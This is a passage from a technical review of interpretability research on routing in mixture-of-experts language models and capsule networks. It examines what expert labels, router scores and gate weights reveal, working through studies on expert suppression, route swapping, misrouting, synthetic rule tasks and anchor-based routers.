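An expert's name can accurately describe when it runs but mislead about what it does. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, had a language model label each sentence of other models' written reasoning as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. They ranked experts by how much more often the router selected them during one of these behaviours than in the text as a whole. They then suppressed chosen experts by setting their router scores below those of all other experts.

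Across four models and four benchmarks, this shortened the models' output by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen experts lengthened the output in 14 of the 16 cases. The comparison slightly favours the method, because Wang and colleagues used separate practice problems to choose the best of several candidate sets but did not select the random sets this way. Still, every set they selected suppressed planning experts, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

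Qwen3.6 still made plans when Wang and colleagues suppressed its planning experts, but it more often planned to wrap up. They went back to 314 points where the model had already reached an answer and was about to start a new stage of reasoning. From each point, they ran it once with normal routing and once with the planning experts suppressed, using the same random seed. With normal routing, the model's next plan was to try a new angle in 23 cases and to wrap up in 23. With the planning experts suppressed, it was to try a new angle in 11 cases and to wrap up in 68.

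Suppressing the "reflection" experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B made the output 5% longer, although their label suggests that this would stop the model from re-checking its work. Predictions based on the labels would have been wrong in both cases.

### Swapping routes between solutions

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) found that, in nine models, the router's scores indicate whether a step in a solution is correct, and changing the scores changes the model's verdict on the step. It also showed that these two findings do not establish that the model uses the routes to tell right from wrong.

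The experiment used 290 pairs of partial solutions to mathematical problems. The two solutions in a pair are identical up to a step that is correct in one and wrong in the other. The model is given a solution and labels that step "correct" or "incorrect". Its margin $M$ is the log-probability of "incorrect" minus that of "correct", each averaged over the answer's tokens. In the eight models with recordings, a simple classifier could use router scores to tell wrong steps from correct ones. Given one of each, it would rate the wrong step as more suspect 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier given only the words of the step.

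Du and colleagues then recorded the router scores from one solution and inserted them while the model read the other, in every routed layer and at every token of the step. The text stayed the same, so only the routes and their weights changed directly. They made the swap in both directions and averaged the results:

$$\text{paired effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Delta M_{\text{correct text, wrong routes}} - \Delta M_{\text{wrong text, correct routes}}\bigr).$$

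$\Delta M$ is the change in the margin caused by the inserted scores. A positive value means that, on average, the verdict moved towards the label of the solution that supplied the routes. $\Delta M$ was positive in all nine models and larger than the effect of random changes of the same size, though only barely in OLMoE. Random changes alone produced much of the effect, about 0.93 in Qwen3-30B-A3B compared with a paired effect of 1.58.

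But the paired effect can be positive even if the routes carry no information about correctness. Suppose the margin is −2 for the correct solution and +2 for the wrong one, and any disturbance reduces the model's confidence. If the margins shrink to −1 and +1, the changes are +1 and −1, and the loss of confidence alone produces a paired effect of 1.

The effect did not depend on using routes from the same problem's other solution. Du and colleagues replaced that paired solution with one from another problem that had a similar kind of error in a similar place. In eight of the nine models, routes from the other problem moved the judgment further than the paired routes did. They reversed 7% to 35% of verdicts, depending on the model, compared with 6% to 23% for the paired routes and 3% to 11% for random changes.

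A better test keeps the text fixed and changes only whether the inserted routes come from a correct or a wrong step:

$$D = M_{\text{routes from a wrong step}} - M_{\text{routes from a correct step}}.$$

Both runs apply a similar disturbance to the same text, so a general loss of confidence cancels out. If inserted routes shrink the margin from −2 to −1 whatever their source, $D$ is 0. $D$ is positive only if routes from wrong steps push the model further towards "incorrect" than the other inserted routes do.

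When Du and colleagues swapped all the routes, $D$ was reliably positive in only one model, GPT-OSS-20B, where it was 0.07 compared with a paired effect of 0.30. With nine independent tests at this threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about one in five. In six models, the data rule out a $D$ larger than 15% of the paired effect. The result for Gemma 4 is less clear because its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.45.

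Swapping hidden states at a single layer and token gave a positive $D$ in eight of the nine models, so the test can detect information about correctness where the model passes it on. Swapping router scores at a single layer and token gave a positive $D$ in none of them. So although information about correctness could be read from the routes, and the routes affected the model's judgments, that effect had little or nothing to do with this information. Showing that a route has a causal effect on a judgment does not by itself show that the model gets information about correctness from that route.

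*RouteVerify* inserts routes from one text into another, which a model never does by itself. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, started from differences that arise naturally. They ran the same model on a question with and without a worked example in front of it. The example changes both the hidden state, from $h$ to $h'$, and the gate weights, from $g$ to $g'$. The change in the experts' combined output splits exactly into two parts:

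$$\sum_i g'_i E_i(h') - \sum_i g_i E_i(h) = \underbrace{\sum_i (g'_i - g_i)\,E_i(h)}_{\text{change of route}} + \underbrace{\sum_i g'_i\bigl(E_i(h') - E_i(h)\bigr)}_{\text{change of content}}.$$

In three models, researchers added only the route part to the run without the example, at every mixture-of-experts layer. This changed the most likely next token in 3.1% to 4.0% of cases, a little under half as often as the example did. Random vectors of the same size had 58% to 74% of the route part's effect. The content part had 5.6 to 80 times the effect of random vectors of its size, so its direction mattered far more than the route part's.

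A router that changes a lot may still have little influence. Among the seven models Caruzzo and colleagues measured, Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of the largest route parts relative to the layer's output but the smallest relative to the whole hidden state. Its expert layers add comparatively little to that state.

### What training does not measure

These experiments ask what a route does. Whether the router chose a good one is a separate matter, and ordinary training hardly checks it. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive the reason from the training signal. If $C$ is the loss on a token, $y$ the layer's output and $T$ the set of selected experts, the derivative of the loss with respect to expert $j$'s score is

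$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial r_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_y C \cdot \bigl(E_j(h) - y\bigr) & \text{if } j \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bracket compares the expert's output with the current mixture. If shifting the mixture towards the expert would lower the loss, training raises the expert's score. If an expert did not run, its output $E_j(h)$ doesn't exist, so this comparison can't be made. In the layer with experts A, B, C and D, where only A and B run, C might have halved the loss, but training on that token would not reveal this. In models that apply the softmax before the selection, the loss affects C's score slightly, but the update doesn't use C's output.

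Load balancing doesn't fill this gap. It can make C run more often, and training then uses C's results on those tokens. But the penalty depends only on how often experts run and on the router's probabilities, so it can't show whether C would have been better for a particular word.

To see how much this matters, Yoon and colleagues compared routes that require the same amount of compute. They took tokens from correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and focused on the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each token, they added random noise to the experts' scores to draw 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 highest-scoring ones. They ran each set and recorded the probability it gave to the actual next token. They then grouped the tokens by their average probability across the alternative sets.

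| | Confident (above 0.9) | Ambiguous (0.5 to 0.9) | Fragile (0.5 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's own choice is the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, the router almost never chose the best set, which did better than the router's choice by 20.4 percentage points. In three other models, the gap on such tokens ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is "uninformative" where its choice matters most.

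That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. A router that chose at random would pick the best of 33 sets 3% of the time, so the router's 0.8% is worse than chance. Yet its choice was among the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly better than the 30.3% expected by chance. Both results would be expected if the alternatives were scattered around the router's choice, because the set at the centre is seldom the best.

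Part of the gap also comes from picking the best alternative in hindsight. If the alternatives varied around the router's choice with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would be about 21 points higher on average, even if nobody could have predicted which it would be. Yoon and colleagues note that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the next token was a lucky draw. The experiment shows that better sets of experts existed for these tokens, but it can't show that a router could have recognised them in advance.

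Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, offer some evidence that useful experts go unchosen. They estimated each expert's value by removing it on difficult tokens and measuring how much the loss rose. While the model ran, they added a small bonus to the router's probabilities for valuable experts. They also activated more experts in some layers and fewer in others, keeping the total the same. Together, the two changes raised factual accuracy by 3.1% on average. They measured an expert's value only on tokens for which the router had selected it, so its value on other tokens is an assumption.

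### Retraining only the routers

Retraining a router can show whether it can learn better choices. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the router in the last layer, about 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. For each difficult token, they sampled alternative routes. If the best one beat the current choice, they trained the router to prefer it, more strongly the larger the improvement.

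The retrained Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B solved slightly more competition problems at most of the numbers of attempts tested. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a check that some improvement is possible, not as a method for improving routers. On the original solutions, the new router chose the best of 33 routes for 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the model's average probability for the right next token at these points fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, so better ranks did not bring better predictions, though the set of fragile tokens also changed slightly. The retrained models were compared with the untouched ones, and training the same router in the ordinary way on the same solutions would show whether the information about unchosen routes made the difference.

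In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) trained only the routers of another model, OLMoE, on general instruction data. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely rose, from 51.3% to 52.0%. When they also gave the routers in layers 9 to 15 a summary of the attention weights on the most recent tokens, the score reached 55.4%. This further gain comes from the new information and the parameters that process it, so it doesn't show that the old routers routed tokens badly with the information they had.

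The retrained routers also changed the model's attention, although the attention parameters were frozen. Language models often direct much of their attention to the first token of a text, which is called an attention sink. When Kosmopoulou and colleagues changed the routers from layer 9 onwards, the sink grew stronger from layer 10 onwards. This delay is expected because attention comes before the router within a layer, so a change in layer 9 can first reach attention in layer 10. The consistent direction of the change is more informative. It means that some of a route's effect on the answer may pass through attention in later layers, where a record of experts would not show it.

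Kosmopoulou and colleagues suggest that the stronger sink may be one way the new routers improve performance in mathematics. They have not tested this. One test would be to restore the old attention weights and check whether the gain disappears. With the new input in every layer, however, accuracy on MMLU fell by about 2 points on average, and the losses were mostly in subjects that depend on recall, such as biology and history.

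The new input also makes the routers harder to explain. Their scores are no longer linear in the hidden state and now depend on recent attention weights, so a list of sparse-autoencoder features would explain only part of each routing choice.

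## Tests on tasks whose structure is known in advance

Nobody knows which expert ought to handle a given word of ordinary text, so researchers can't check whether a router has found the right division of labour. Route maps of photographs have the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by building the task themselves. If they generate data from four rules and give a network four modules, they know what a perfect division would look like and can compare the routes with it.

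### Capsule networks and the tree of parts

Capsule networks are an early design whose inventors said in advance what the routes should mean. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) wanted a network to recognise an object by assembling its parts. Each capsule was meant to represent one kind of thing, such as a loop, a stroke or the digit 9. The length of its output vector represents the probability that the thing is in the image, and the direction represents properties such as position, size and slant.

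Each capsule divides its output among the capsules of the next layer, its possible parents. For a capsule $i$ with output $u_i$ and a possible parent $j$, the network first computes a prediction of the parent's output, $\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$, where $W_{ij}$ is a learned matrix. A loop might predict a 9 of a certain size and slant, and a stroke below the loop might predict the same 9. If many predictions agree, the 9 is probably there. The routing-by-agreement algorithm uses this idea as follows:

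1. Set a routing score $b_{ij}$ to 0 for every capsule and possible parent.
2. Turn each capsule's scores into couplings, which sum to one over its parents: $c_{ij} = e^{b_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{b_{ik}}$.
3. For each parent, add up the predictions, weighted by the couplings: $s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}$.
4. Shrink each total to a length below 1 without changing its direction: $v_j = \dfrac{\|s_j\|^2}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,\dfrac{s_j}{\|s_j\|}$.
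5. Add the agreement between prediction and result to the score: $b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds (Sabour and colleagues recommend three). The last $v_j$ is the parent's output.

Suppose a capsule for loops has two possible parents, the digits 9 and 6. Its scores start at 0, so it splits its output 0.5/0.5. If its prediction has an agreement of 1.0 with the output for 9 and −0.2 with the output for 6, these are added to the scores. Since $e^{1.0}$ is about 2.72 and $e^{-0.2}$ about 0.82, the couplings move to 0.77 and 0.23. A second update with the same agreements would move them to 0.92 and 0.08. In practice the agreements change too, because the output for 9 now contains more of the loop capsule's prediction.

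The couplings work like gate weights, although no separate router computes them. Sabour and colleagues describe the result as a parse tree carved out of the fixed network "like a sculpture is carved from a rock". The active capsules are its nodes, and the couplings join each part to the whole it belongs to. If this is right, the routes explain the network's answer by showing which parts led to it, such as the loop and the stroke that make up a 9.

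The paper's evidence is about accuracy. With a single round of routing, the couplings stay at their starting values, so comparing one round with three shows what routing adds. On pairs of overlapping digits, the error fell from 7.5% to 5.2%. On single digits it fell only from 0.29% to 0.25%, and it didn't fall at all without an extra training term for reconstructing the image. These gains don't show that the couplings form a tree. The network also routes between only one pair of layers, from 1,152 small capsules to ten digit capsules, which leaves little room for a hierarchy.

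### Looking for the tree

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for the tree directly. They trained 121 network designs, with one to eight routing layers, on handwritten digits or on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They tested the digit networks on AffNIST, a set of randomly rotated, sheared, resized and shifted digits.

If the couplings form a tree of parts, they should differ between images, because different images combine parts differently. Mitterreiter and colleagues therefore measured how much each capsule's couplings vary. Let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation, over all images, of a capsule's coupling to parent $j$, and let $n$ be the number of parents that are in use. The score is

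$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}.$$

The score is 0 if the couplings never change, and $n$ if the capsule sends everything to one parent at a time and uses all $n$ equally often. They interpret it as the number of parents a capsule uses, but this is only roughly right, since a capsule that switched cleanly between two of seven parents would score 2.9 rather than 2. The table compares their results for a network with five capsule layers, averaged over ten training runs, with the score for such a switch.

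| Couplings from | Parents in use | Measured score | Score for a clean two-way switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 14.9 of 16 | 4.50 | 4.0 |
| Layer 2 | 7.0 of 16 | 1.72 | 2.9 |
| Layer 3 | 5.9 of 16 | 1.79 | 2.7 |
| Layer 4 | 10 of 10 | 3.78 | 3.3 |

In the middle of the network, the couplings vary less than they would if each capsule alternated between just two parents. Mitterreiter and colleagues call the routing almost static. They attribute the greater variation in the last layer to the training objective, which acts directly on the digit capsules.

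Static couplings alone wouldn't rule out a tree. A capsule that stood for wheels could always send its output to "car", and the tree would still change from image to image as capsules switched on and off. But all 16 capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so they can't stand for parts that some digits have and others lack.

Rotating or shifting an image should also leave its parts present. Mitterreiter and colleagues compared the length of each capsule's output before and after such changes. The lengths should have stayed the same, but they matched less closely as the changes grew stronger.

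The table also shows that many capsules drop out. In the fourth layer, 63% were dead, meaning that their output stayed near zero for every image. In a deeper network, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead, which left three to distinguish ten digits. Mitterreiter and colleagues trace this to the training signal. If $L$ is the loss,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_{j|i}}\,u_i^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_{j|i}}.$$

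The update to a capsule's outgoing matrices is proportional to the capsule's output, and the signal that could increase that output again is proportional to those matrices, so once both are close to zero, neither can recover.

They conclude that no parse tree emerges and that capsule networks probably can't scale beyond toy examples. The evidence against the tree is strong for the original algorithm, but they didn't test later kinds of capsule network. Their remarks on accuracy are less reliable. They say that networks are more accurate when all couplings have the same fixed value than when routing sets them. This is true of all 21 digit networks they compared, by 3 to 8 points, but routing does at least as well in all 21 CIFAR-10 networks.

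AffNIST has no labels for loops and strokes, so this test could only check for properties that any tree of parts would have, not whether the couplings matched the correct tree.

### Simpler trees after pruning

Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, interpret capsules more favourably. They round the couplings to as few levels as possible without losing accuracy. For each image, the rounded couplings to the predicted digit form a string, which they treat as the image's tree. For each digit, they count how often each string occurs among the images that the network assigns to that digit, and compute the entropy of these frequencies in bits.

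The entropy of an ordinary capsule network's trees averaged 9.53 bits across the digits. It would be about 10 bits if each of the roughly 1,000 test images of a digit had its own tree. Renzulli and colleagues then trained the network with a method that pushes unimportant parameters to zero. It removed 85.5% of the parameters, and the entropy fell to 4.16 bits, equivalent to about 18 equally common trees per digit, while accuracy stayed at 99.56%. For images classified as 0, the number of distinct trees fell from 972 to 40.

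Mitterreiter and colleagues found that couplings vary too little, whereas an ordinary network here has a different tree for almost every image. Both findings can be true, because their measure depends on the size of the variation, while two trees count as different if any coupling differs at all. A tree in this network is a string of 1,152 couplings. Even if each coupling independently had only a 1% chance of leaving its usual level, only about one image in 100,000 would have the usual string.

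This also makes low entropy an ambiguous sign. When a parameter matrix is zero, its prediction is zero for every image, so part of the string stops varying whether or not the rest forms a sensible tree. A network whose couplings never change has zero entropy. In the ordinary network, entropy was only 1.83 bits after the first pass through the training data, when the couplings had barely changed from their starting values.

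Renzulli and colleagues offer some evidence that the simpler trees are meaningful. When they overlaid images that shared a tree, the overlays showed common parts of a 7 or a 9, or zeros with a similar slant. But they chose which clusters to show, and nobody had labelled the parts.

The benefit almost disappeared when the network included the original design's image-reconstruction component. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories of photograph, entropy fell from 5.18 to 3.15 bits, but accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 54.0%. Renzulli extended this work in a doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024), and still concluded that low-entropy capsules extract more concise relations between parts and wholes.

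### Data generated from known rules

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, removed the uncertainty about the correct answer by generating the data from rules. In their simplest task, each example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that names one of $R$ rules. The target is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2,$$

where each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If one rule is $x_1 + x_2$ and another is $x_1 - x_2$, the inputs 2 and 3 should give 5 or −1, depending on the label. The ideal network has one module per rule and sends each example to the right module. Mittal and colleagues also built versions for attention layers and for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. In these, the rule can change from one step to the next.

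They compared four systems with roughly the same number of parameters.

| System | What decides the gate weights |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth routing | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |
| Routing told the rule | A learned gate that receives only the rule label |
| Learned routing | Learned gates that receive the label and the numbers |
| Undivided network | Nothing, since there is only one module |

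The gap between ground-truth routing and the undivided network shows how much a perfect division helps, and the gap between the two learned systems shows whether the numbers interfere with the gates' use of the label.

Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, each system in the table can compute everything the systems above it can. A learned gate can reproduce the ground-truth routing by copying the rule label. If it doesn't, the problem is in training, since the network can represent that routing.

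### Measuring collapse and specialisation

A module can go unused, or several modules can share every rule, and these failures call for different measures. For collapse, let $p(m)$ be module $m$'s average gate weight when all rules are equally common. One measure looks at the least used module:

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m).$$

It is 0 when all modules get equal use and 1 when at least one is never used. For specialisation, Mittal and colleagues measure how much the choice of module reveals about the rule, using the mutual information:

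$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r} p(m,r)\,\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}.$$

Here $p(m,r)$ is the share of all gate weight that goes to module $m$ on examples of rule $r$. $S$ is 0 when each rule has its own module and 1 when gate weight is split among the modules in the same way for every rule.

Suppose a network with two rules and two modules has these average gate weights:

| | Module A | Module B |
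|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rule 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Module A gets 0.55 of the weight overall and module B gets 0.45, so $C$ is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. The mutual information is 0.40 bits out of a possible 1, so $S$ is 0.60. This is a poor score for a division most people would find quite clear in a chart, so moderate values of $S$ need careful interpretation. Alignment, another of their measures, is easier to picture. It compares the table with the nearest perfect assignment, which here would require moving an average of 15% of each rule's weight to the other module.

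Applying both formulas to four cases shows why neither is enough alone.

| | Weight of A under rule 1 | Weight of A under rule 2 | Collapse $C$ | Specialisation $S$ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect division | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The example | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Even mixing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything to A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mixing tasks evenly across modules produces as little collapse as dividing the tasks perfectly between them. A network could therefore satisfy load balancing without any of its modules specialising.

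### What happened as the rules increased

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, always giving the modular systems as many modules as rules. Ground-truth routing performed best in most comparisons. Its advantage was small when there were few rules, and the undivided network often did as well or better. The advantage grew with the number of rules, so dividing the work well among modules does help when a task has many rules.

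The networks with learned routing mostly failed to find the tasks' known structure. They usually beat the undivided network, but often only by a little. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the gate only the rule label helped somewhat with collapse and slightly with specialisation, though such a gate only has to match labels to modules.

The design of the modules probably explains part of this. Each module receives the rule label as well as the numbers, so it can learn several rules and use the label to choose between them. The network can then answer correctly without dividing the work among its modules. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that routes follow a task's structure, even when that structure is this simple.

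Mittal and colleagues list several limits. The rules are linear and equally common, the training data is unlimited, and they didn't tune the training settings for each system. The gates are also soft, so every module runs for every example, whereas top-k routing runs only the selected modules. They suggest load balancing as a possible remedy, but their networks didn't use it.

### How collapse starts

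*Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) explains collapse with an even simpler task. In a routing network, a router repeatedly picks a module and applies it to the current hidden state. In the task, the data points are scattered around two straight lines, and each module can learn one line. The correct solution gives each line its own module.

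For example, suppose the lines have slopes 2 and −2, and three modules start with slopes 0.5, 6 and −7. If the inputs have a variance of 1, a module's average squared error on a line is the square of the difference between their slopes.

| Module's starting slope | Error on the line with slope 2 | Error on the line with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 16 | 64 |
| −7 | 81 | 25 |

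The module that starts at 0.5 is the best choice for both lines, so the router sends it all the points. Training on both lines moves its slope to 0, where its error is 4 on each. Either of the other modules could reach an error of 0 if it trained on one line alone, but their current errors are at least 16, so the router keeps choosing the first module. Picking the module with the lowest current error at every step therefore leads to a bad solution.

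Rosenbaum and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a router that can choose a separate path for each example may fit small groups of points, including their noise. Three modules and up to three steps already allow 39 sequences. An overly flexible router creates paths that correspond to nothing general, whereas an overly rigid one puts different kinds of input on the same path. If a path has only a few examples on it, an observer couldn't easily tell whether it reflects a narrow category or overfitting.

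They then tested routing on CIFAR-100, whose 100 categories of photograph fall into 20 named groups, and treated each group as a task. Routing worked when each task had its own small router, which meant the system knew the task in advance. When a single router had to choose using only the hidden states, accuracy was close to chance. Using a separate router for each layer helped, but many training methods then collapsed, and the best accuracy was still about 30% below that of the systems with task labels.

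The labels helped far more in the CIFAR-100 system than in Mittal and colleagues' experiments, but they also had a larger role. Each label selected a router that served only one task, so part of the division was built in. Mittal and colleagues only passed the label to a shared gate, which still had to learn how to use it.

### Pathways among experts of unequal size

Experts in most networks are interchangeable at the start of training, so expert 3 in one run has no counterpart in another. In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using experts of different sizes. Their models have three layers, each with a recurrent network of 16 neurons, another of 32, and a connection that skips the layer. They trained these models on 82 short tasks from neuroscience, such as deciding whether to respond to a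 signal. The input indicates which task is active.

Nobody knows the correct route for each task, so Cook and colleagues set three requirements for calling a route a pathway. Separately trained models should use similar routes for the same task. The route should still work after the experts outside it are removed. Different groups of tasks should have different routes.

To compare models, they gave each task a complexity score, which averages the following sum over time:

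$$\sum_j w_j s_j^2,$$

where $w_j$ is an expert's gate weight and $s_j$ its number of neurons. Skipping costs nothing. A layer that gives 0.5 to the skip connection, 0.3 to the small expert and 0.2 to the large one scores 0.3 × 256 + 0.2 × 1,024 = 281.6.

In the basic model, the scores were almost uncorrelated between runs, with an average correlation of 0.03 over 20 runs. Adding the complexity score to the training objective as a penalty raised the correlation to 0.15. Keeping the penalty small while the model performed a task badly, and increasing it as the model improved, raised the correlation to 0.71. So unequal experts don't develop consistent routes by themselves, but a suitable penalty during training can produce them.

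The modified objective makes the size of the correlation less surprising. It pushes tasks towards small experts once the model can do them, which happens sooner for easy tasks, so the same easy tasks should get low scores in every run. Two models with similar complexity scores use similar amounts of computation on a task, but they may follow different routes, because the score doesn't record which layers use the large expert.

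The removal test suggests that gate weights can be a poor guide to importance. When Cook and colleagues blocked every expert whose weight was below 0.025, the basic model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 16%. A drawing of the model's routes would probably leave out connections that faint. Cook and colleagues made the models more robust by randomly switching off low-weight experts during training. The same removal then lowered accuracy from about 86% to between 74% and 78% (the text and a figure caption differ slightly). They describe the drawback of this training as minor, although it lowered accuracy before any removal by about 12 points.

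To test for distinct routes, they sorted the tasks into ten groups by expert use. The final model had a few large groups and many small ones, while the basic model's groups were more even in size. This is the weakest of the three results, because the clustering method produces ten groups whatever the data look like. Blocking the largest expert in each layer gave better evidence. In the final model, this barely affected performance on easy tasks but reduced it on difficult ones, while in the basic model it ruined performance on nearly all tasks.

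### From small tasks to large models

The networks in these tests are tiny, and most lack the load balancing and top-k routing of current language models. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) fills some of these gaps with experiments on several known tasks. Ordinary training and training with a load-balancing penalty both gave diffuse routes, with no clear match between tasks and experts. A penalty that encouraged sending each task to its own expert produced a clear match, and accuracy was about the same in all three cases. Load balancing evidently doesn't produce the specialisation that Mittal and colleagues found missing, and accuracy is again no guide to whether the routes are readable.

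*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, under favourable conditions, a mixture of experts can discover hidden clusters in its data. By chance, some neurons start out slightly better suited to one cluster's task. Early training strengthens these neurons, and the router then learns to send that cluster's inputs to the experts that contain them. But the proof assumes that the parts are trained in stages and that the experts are reset once the router has learned, whereas engineers normally train everything together.

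In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026), a search method split 20 clusters of points between two experts exactly as the researchers had planned, with 7 ring-shaped clusters going to one and 13 linear clusters to the other. The two shapes called for different kinds of expert, which strongly favoured separating them. Experts in a language model usually share one design, so differences in design don't favour a particular split.

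*MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) uses a setting closer to language models. It mixes text from clearly separate domains and adds a reference router that assigns experts by domain but treats tokens that occur in every domain differently. This router outperformed every learned method tested, much as ground-truth routing did for Mittal and colleagues. So learned routing falls short of ideal routing on text as well as on adding and subtracting numbers, although the test still depends on domains chosen because they are easy to separate.

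The idea of a perfect division is the hardest thing to carry over from these tasks to language models. The measures of specialisation assume that each rule can have its own module, which is possible when there are as many modules as rules. In a language model, as *RouterInterp* points out, each expert has to cover several topics. An expert that does so hasn't necessarily failed to specialise, and may be part of a sensible division of the work.

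Small tasks can therefore refute general claims about routing, but they can't be used to estimate how often those claims fail in large models. They show that a network can perform well even when its routes don't match a simple, known structure, so good performance alone isn't enough to show that a large model's routes reflect the structure of its task. Researchers could learn more by adding a few artificial rules to the training text of a language model with ordinary routing and load balancing, then checking which experts handle them.

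## Networks designed so that their gates can be read

Engineers built most of the networks described so far for accuracy or efficiency, and researchers tried to interpret their routes afterwards. Engineers designed a few others, including capsule networks, to have readable routes from the start.

In 2022, Ismail and colleagues proposed Interpretable Mixture of Experts, a network of this kind for structured data such as tables. Its experts are simple models, such as linear ones, and a gate assigns each example to an expert. If a loan application goes to an expert that adds 3 points for a steady income and subtracts 2 for a missed payment, anyone can check how the expert reached its score. Linear experts are too simple for most language tasks, so designers of language models have tried to make other parts of the calculation readable.

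### An anchor for each expert

In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) gave each expert an anchor, a learned vector as long as the hidden state. The router scores expert $i$ by the cosine similarity between the hidden state $h$ and the anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i = \tau\,\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\|h\|\,\|a_i\|}.$$

The multiplier $\tau$ is also learned and ends up near 10. With $\tau = 10$, a token with a similarity of 0.8 to one expert's anchor and 0.6 to another's gives those experts scores of 8 and 6. If only these two experts ran, their gate weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.

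To show that the routes make sense, Ternovtsii and Bilak traced the sentence "The film was released in December 1995 and received positive reviews" through the first layer. The table gives the highest-weighted expert for six of the sentence's words.

| Word | Gate weight | Tokens typical of that expert |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.95 | film, Qu, movie |
| released | 0.89 | recorded, released, built |
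| December | 0.74 | August, September, July |
| 1995 | 0.56 | Tri, cost, red |
| positive | 0.81 | is, Bell, Mah |
| reviews | 0.72 | a hyphen, und, % |

Only the first three choices are easy to understand. Ternovtsii and Bilak also say that "was" and "received" share experts, but the shared expert has only 24% of the weight for "received". The other 76% goes to an expert whose typical tokens are "Dr", "considered" and "season". The first layer should be the easiest to read, because context affects it least.

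They trained matching models with ordinary linear routers to see whether anchors produce more coherent experts. Three language models rated every active expert in one pair of models, based on its ten most characteristic tokens. The experts with anchors scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under both kinds of router, the raters classed 44% to 54% of experts as syntactic, meaning that they handled punctuation, suffixes or function words, and 18% to 37% as handling a topic. "Semantic" therefore describes only a minority of these anchors, although a syntactic expert, such as one for commas, can still be readable.

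Anchors have little effect on performance. Perplexity was slightly worse than with linear routing under one training schedule (12.57 against 12.45, where lower is better) and slightly better under another (12.52 against 12.57). The anchor router needs about three times as much computation as the linear one, but routing is a small part of the total.

Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the advantage of anchors is that people can inspect them directly, which they say is not possible with a linear gate. The difference is smaller than that. A linear router's score can be written as

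$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|\,\|h\|\cos(w_i, h),$$

so anyone can divide out the two lengths and read the same kind of similarity from an ordinary router. Anchors do make the scores easier to compare, because a similarity of 0.9 means the same in every layer and a raw score of 9 doesn't.

A similarity score also explains little if nobody knows what the hidden state represents. In this model, the hidden state and the anchor are both lists of 512 numbers without predefined meanings. We call one anchor the "film" anchor because film words go to its expert, so saying that "film" went there because it resembles the film anchor only restates the routing log. The label would explain more if it predicted routes that nobody had used to choose it, for example whether "cinema" goes to the same expert, or whether "film" still does in a sentence about a film of oil. Ternovtsii and Bilak didn't test their labels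 in this way or remove any experts.

### Experts with one neuron each

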